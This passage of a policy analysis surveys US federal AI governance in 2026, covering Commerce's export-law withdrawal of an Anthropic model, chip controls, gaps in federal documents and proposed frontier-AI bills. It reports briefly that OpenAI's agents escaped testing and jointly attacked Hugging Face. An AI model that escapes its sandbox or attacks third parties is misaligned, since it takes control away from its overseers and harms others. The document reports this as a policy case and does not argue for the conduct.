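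The export rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. That exclusion weakens an argument Commerce could make in reply, that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. This method is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained of it. Another problem for Commerce was that the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, while its letter applied to every foreigner and did not identify a military use.

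The Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been much safer legally. They rest on the same 1977 emergency statute that the Supreme Court ruled does not authorize tariffs, and that statute protects the exchange of "informational materials". A company that had lost access sued on 23 June, but the government backed down a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore withdraw a product worldwide without giving any other a formal chance to object. Skipping review saves time, which is valuable in an emergency, but it also removes the second opinion that defenders of divided authority count on.

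The restriction was also poorly suited to the danger, because nationality does little to predict whether someone will misuse a model. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a hospital's security team in Lyon. Axios noted that the withdrawal had weakened allied countries' cyber defences.

The letter may still have changed how companies treat the voluntary review. Developers now know what Commerce might do if they refuse one. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, describes the result as de facto licensing and notes that the administration had still not published its framework in mid-October.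 Such a system may well keep some dangerous models off the market, but outsiders cannot tell because they do not know which models it covers or what a developer must show.

### Export controls on chips

Commerce has much firmer authority over hardware, because BIS decides which foreign customers may buy advanced AI chips. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million of them to China and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to licensing records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the chip concerned, Lau, Frame and colleagues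 (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 16 November BIS filed an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from renting the computing power they cannot buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing such companies with more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule formally deleted a Biden-era control on model weights, so BIS gave up the clearest basis it had for restricting models themselves. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. These controls can slow a Chinese developer, and in that sense they are among the strongest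 powers any agency has over AI. But their goal is to keep an advantage over a rival country, and an American company can still buy as many chips as it can afford without showing anyone that it can control what it trains on them.

### What federal AI documents discuss

Another way to look for gaps is to count how often documents about AI governance discuss each risk. In 2025 the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorted more than 950 laws, standards and other documents by the risks they discuss. The researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the rest, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. Risks from interactions between AI agents were among the least discussed.

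A later study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the question to the US government. It scored 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 against each of 24 risks. A document earned the top score for a risk only if it described specific measures in some detail, usually in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
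|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Unreliable performance | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 25 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Interacting AI agents | 9 (1%) | 1 |

The study also reports 160 documents on fraud and 112 on cyberattacks and weapons, but these figures may be swapped. The appendix prints the definition of cyber weapons beside the fraud label and the definition of fraud beside the label for cyberattacks. A swap would help explain why only 20 percent of the documents counted as fraud mention finance.

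Officials wrote far more about protecting AI systems from attackers than about AI systems that act against their owners' wishes. The figure for interacting agents is striking in hindsight, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together six months after the study's cut-off date. Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, who rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. But fewer than 30 percent of the documents in any broad category of risk mention finance.

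These counts are a poor guide to what agencies can do. The collection leaves out most general laws, including Section 5 and the Civil Rights Act, which give agencies some of their firmest powers over AI. This makes discrimination look neglected, although it is one of the risks the law covers better. Finance also has many regulators whose statutes never mention AI. The counts overstate the weight of documents that bind nobody, because the study counts a bill that died in committee the same as an enacted statute. Loss of control, though, is poorly covered both in the collection and in general law, since officials have written little about it and no general statute makes up for that.

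The classifications need some caution because a systematic check of them was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative published the *MIT AI Governance Map*, which covers more than 1,000 documents. The *MIT AI Governance Map* also warns that the language model misapplied one category, "governance failure", so badly that its apparent popularity is unreliable. Hung and colleagues still list it among the most discussed risks, with 267 documents.

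### Staff and money

Agencies need staff to use their powers. In late 2022 Lawrence and colleagues examined 45 legal requirements on AI in two executive orders and a statute, and could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of them. About half the agencies had not published the required list of their own AI uses. The researchers blamed missing expertise, weak leadership, too few staff, and vague instructions that left some agencies unsure whether they were covered. The review relied on public documents, so the share of requirements carried out was probably somewhat higher.

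That finding is now out of date. The Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before. But an agency can use a chatbot to summarise public comments without knowing how to judge whether a frontier model is safe.

Some agencies that would have to make such judgements have shrunk. The health department announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, though it said reviewers and inspectors would keep theirs. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, lost roughly a third of its staff that year. In June 2026 Executive Order 14409 gave CISA a part in work due within 30 days, which included protecting civilian networks, helping states with their defences and setting up a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities. The order relied on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service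 notes that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it. The order also directed the government's personnel office to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists, which should help eventually.

### Powers that agencies leave unused

An agency can stop using the powers in the first table without losing them. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. Most discrimination by AI takes this form, because a model trained on old hiring records rarely has an explicit rule against women. Title VII still forbids disparate impact and applicants can still sue, but a federal investigation has become much less likely.

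Learning whether an agency's action prevented any harm is even harder, and few studies of AI regulation examine it. Cars are an exception because crashes leave records. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards to its Autopilot system. Cars with the fix continued to crash, and in April 2024 NHTSA, which had crash reports from before and after the recall, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Nobody has a similar count of the people who asked a chatbot for help with a pathogen, were refused and gave up. For that kind of risk, an agency would have to test the safeguard by hiring experts to try to get past it, and at present it would need the developer's permission to do so before release.

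## One regulator, a coordinator or stronger existing agencies

Congress could respond to these gaps by creating a regulator for advanced AI, by setting up an expert body to advise and coordinate existing agencies, or by giving those agencies more power and staff. Some people want none of these because they think general law is good enough. The three most serious bills of December 2026 all propose a new regulator inside the Commerce Department.

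### A dedicated regulator

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) made the best-known early case for a single regulator. Tutt compared complex algorithms to drugs, which can also work without anyone fully understanding how. He thought that criminal law and private lawsuits would not be enough to deal with the harm such algorithms could do. He wanted a politically independent federal agency with expert staff to approve certain classes of algorithm before they reached the market. He also sketched a scale of algorithms, from programs that follow fixed instructions to systems that can improve themselves.

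An agency like this might have prevented some of what went wrong in the summer of 2026. It could have required OpenAI to show that its sandbox worked before the agents started, and the Commerce Department would have had less reason to stretch export law to stop a release. The agency would have made little difference to the copyright dispute or to recalls of medical software.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warns that approval could turn into "check-box certification", distract from the enforcement of existing law and invite capture by industry. Capture can happen without corruption. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its examiners, who worked alongside the banks they supervised, had become too deferential to them. AI specialists would be at least as exposed, because the companies they inspect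 are also their most likely future employers. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* objects to any approval before sale and describes it as part of an "onslaught" of proposed AI rules.

Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to do the job. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the blueprint's main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. This is a good reason to fund work on these methods first and to be modest about what approval means. It is a weaker reason to delay creating a regulator, because tests are likely to be developed sooner if a regulator needs them to make decisions.

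Tutt's plan has held up worst on political independence. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss the agency's head at will, so a company seeking a favourable decision would need to persuade only one person.

### An adviser and coordinator

Ryan Calo, a law professor, proposed something smaller in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution. The commission's engineers and lawyers would advise other agencies, legislators and courts on machines that those bodies did not understand. It would not write rules, at least at first. One of his examples was the inquiry into Toyota cars that seemed to accelerate by themselves. The road safety regulator could not settle whether the electronics were at fault, so it borrowed engineers from NASA, who found no electronic cause after ten months of work. Calo thought the government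 should not have to improvise like this whenever software went wrong.

Such a body could have helped the FTC work out how to measure accuracy, and helped the agencies that never answered the White House's 2020 question about their powers over AI. But it would not have closed the coverage gaps, because advice does not give an agency powers beyond those in its statute.

Advisory bodies are also easy to ignore or abolish. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, received about 750 reports from it, and closed it in 1995. The National Transportation Safety Board has lasted much longer. It cannot order an airline to do anything, yet regulators and companies adopt most of its recommendations, surely partly because it can demand evidence after a crash and publish what it finds. A coordinator for AI would probably need the same powers.

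The nearest existing body is the White House's Super Intelligence Force. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. It did so only two months after the president announced its creation, but it has no evident way to enforce the deadline.

### More power for existing agencies

Alex Engler argued for strengthening existing agencies in a 2023 Brookings paper, *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*. He wanted them to be able to subpoena data, models and documents about algorithms that make important decisions, and to set rules for algorithms they judged critical in their own fields. The employment regulator, for example, could then examine a hiring model at the firm that built it, instead of working back from the employer through several contractors. Dobbs-Allsopp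 and colleagues would rely mainly on powers that agencies already have, so most of their plan could start without Congress.

This design keeps specialist knowledge where it is, but a model that escapes during a test falls in no agency's field. Congress could assign that hazard to one. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises a bill that would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI, including classified tests. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience with classified work and large computers. But it answered "None" when the White House asked what authority it had over AI, which suggests that its role depends heavily on a clear instruction.

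Staffing would be the main difficulty. Suppose the government could attract 200 people able to evaluate frontier models. In one agency, they could form teams for hacking, biology and the control of AI agents. If they were spread evenly over twenty agencies, each would have ten, and most would lack an expert in at least one of these subjects. The likely new problem is therefore agencies with strong powers but too few experts to use them. A president could also tell the agencies to neglect those powers, as happened with disparate impact cases.

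### Leaving it to general law

ICLE, the research centre that criticised both sides of the FTC's argument with Colorado, prefers to rely on laws that do not mention any technology. There is a good case for this, since general law was enough in the Workado case and laws written for a specific technology go out of date. If legislators define a dangerous model by the computing power used to train it, a model trained with less may be just as dangerous two years later.

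The argument is weakest where the harm could exceed what anyone could pay. A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage can lose only $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it about a tenth of the proper incentive to be careful.

### Two earlier consolidations

Twice this century, Congress has moved large sets of duties from existing agencies into a new one. In 2002 it created the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed 22 agencies. In 2010 it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over consumer financial protection from seven agencies.

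The CFPB had its best result in making requirements consistent. For more than thirty years, mortgage lenders had to give borrowers two overlapping sets of forms, one designed by the Federal Reserve and the other by the housing department. Congress told the two agencies to combine the forms in 1996, but they failed to do so. The CFPB combined them in a rule that it completed in 2013 and that took effect in 2015. Its own assessment in 2020 found that borrowers could find and compare the important figures more easily, though lenders had spent a median of about $146 per mortgage on the change. The bureau was assessing its own rule, but the earlier agencies' failure to combine the forms is documented.

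The bureau took a year to open after the statute passed, and then had no director for nearly six more months because Republican senators refused to confirm one until Congress changed its structure. Without a director, it could not use its new powers over nonbank lenders.

The CFPB did not notice everything either. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2013 that Wells Fargo staff were opening accounts customers had not asked for. The Los Angeles city attorney, who had no special mandate for banking, sued the bank in 2015, and the CFPB fined it $100 million in 2016. The fact that a local prosecutor sued first is some support for leaving states their powers even where a capable federal regulator exists.

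The bureau's later history shows the risk of putting a task in one agency. Congress had tried to protect the bureau by giving it a single director whom the president could remove only for cause, and money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual budgets. The Supreme Court struck down the protection from removal in 2020. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered the staff to stop most work and tried to cut their number from about 1,700 to about 200, which courts blocked for a time. Congress also lowered the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half that year. The seven agencies had given the bureau powers and experienced people, so they could not easily take the work back.

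The merger that created the Department of Homeland Security went worse. The Government Accountability Office put it on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003 and warned that a change on this scale can take five to seven years. Twenty years later the department's computer systems and financial management were still on the list. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had reported directly to the president, lost its disaster preparedness programmes after joining the new department and then responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The agency's inexperienced leadership was also to blame for the poor response. Congress returned most of the preparedness programmes to the agency in 2006.

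*Crisis Bureaucracy*, a 2006 article by Dara Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast, found that agencies such as the Coast Guard received new security duties without enough new money, so they had to take people away from their older work. A merged AI regulator could create the same problem if it moved some of the FDA's device reviewers to frontier models, leaving fewer to review applications for X-ray software.

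The current bills would add an office for frontier models and leave the FDA, the FTC and the other existing agencies as they are. Because no agencies would be merged, this would avoid most of what went wrong at Homeland Security. But the office would still have to find staff, and the president could still do to it what he did to the CFPB.

### The three bills

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. She released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service.

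| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
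| Required before release | No binding federal safety standard; the July text requires a published report | Government approval | Tests against government standards, also before a company uses the model internally |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order in the July text | The government, by refusing approval | Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

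Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest, and as written it is. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which is exactly Hugging Face's situation. It would let the government's AI testing centre require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight, so officials could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Such limits would also spare companies the antitrust risk of agreeing privately to slow down.

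Its weakness is that most of the measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost at once. Staffing would also be hard, because the government would need enough specialists to work inside every major laboratory. The June draft that preceded FRONTIER would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

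The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal licensing into law, so outsiders could at least read the rules. But a licence, like any approval before release, would come too late to prevent an escape during testing.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July version of FRONTIER shows most clearly how private verification might operate, though the revision may have changed parts of it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a critical safety incident, which includes any loss of control, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. State attorneys general who opt in also receive the reports. If California's had opted in, the state would have learned of OpenAI's escapes without a subpoena, provided that OpenAI noticed them and counted them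 as losses of control, a term the text does not define.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, must also hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The verifier can demand unredacted records at any time and must report at least every six months. A verifier chosen and paid by the developer may be lenient, so the drafters gave it a strong reason to document problems. It loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

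It must also apply an odder standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $30 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $20 billion. If the chance were 2 percent, the expected damage would be $40 billion and the model would fail. No existing test can tell those two models apart, and a developer will naturally be optimistic about the benefits.

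The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the limits on this power:

- A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding.
- The order must state its basis and what the developer has to do to end it.
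- The secretary bears the burden of justifying it at a hearing, and the developer can then go to court.
- No federal official may restrict a model on these grounds in any other way.

Under these rules, the department could hardly have used a confidential letter based on export law to stop Anthropic's models in June, at least if it was worried about a catastrophe. The limits don't address a secretary who fails to act against a favoured company. They also set a high threshold, because a catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that, so the secretary would have had to argue that the next escape might reach it.

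The regulator can raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them, so a developer that learns to build a dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it. The July text is also no faster than the SAFE AI Act. The government has 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and developers have a year from the first licence to hire one, which adds up to about 18 months even if the first licence is issued on the same day as the rules.

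### State laws and Anthropic's draft

The treatment of state laws changed considerably in six months. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By July they had narrowed the preemption to state rules on catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reported that the change won over Public Knowledge. The narrower version would still have overridden much of California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The December versions of all three bills let stronger state laws stand. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

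Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the states' laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Companies do need to know what the rules are, but a frontier developer with billions in revenue can afford to review several statutes, and state enforcement does not depend on the president. The July text would have let state attorneys general sue developers, but not over violations for which the US attorney general was already suing, so a weakly pursued federal case could have delayed a serious state one.

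Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, took the opposite approach. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. That is a serious charge, because the government already has poor means of preventing one. Anthropic's promise to revise the part on state laws answers only some of it. The company may sincerely believe that a modest bill could pass where a strict one would fail, but the bill would also regulate Anthropic itself, and legislators should read any developer's draft with that in mind.

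### After the November elections

Congress has so far been slow to vote on the AI bills it drafts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

They will start from a better position because Democrats will then control Congress. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and probably its next chair, set out six principles for governing frontier AI in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition that asked senators for binding standards set by the government and mandatory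 independent audits, and asked them not to override stronger state laws. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

A bill will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Maloy is so far the only Republican sponsor of any of the three. President Trump may also see little reason to sign, since his officials already decide informally which models are released, and a statute would subject those decisions to deadlines, hearings and court review. If a law passed in mid-2027 with an 18-month delay, its main requirements would take effect around the end of 2028, just before the next president takes office and chooses who enforces them.
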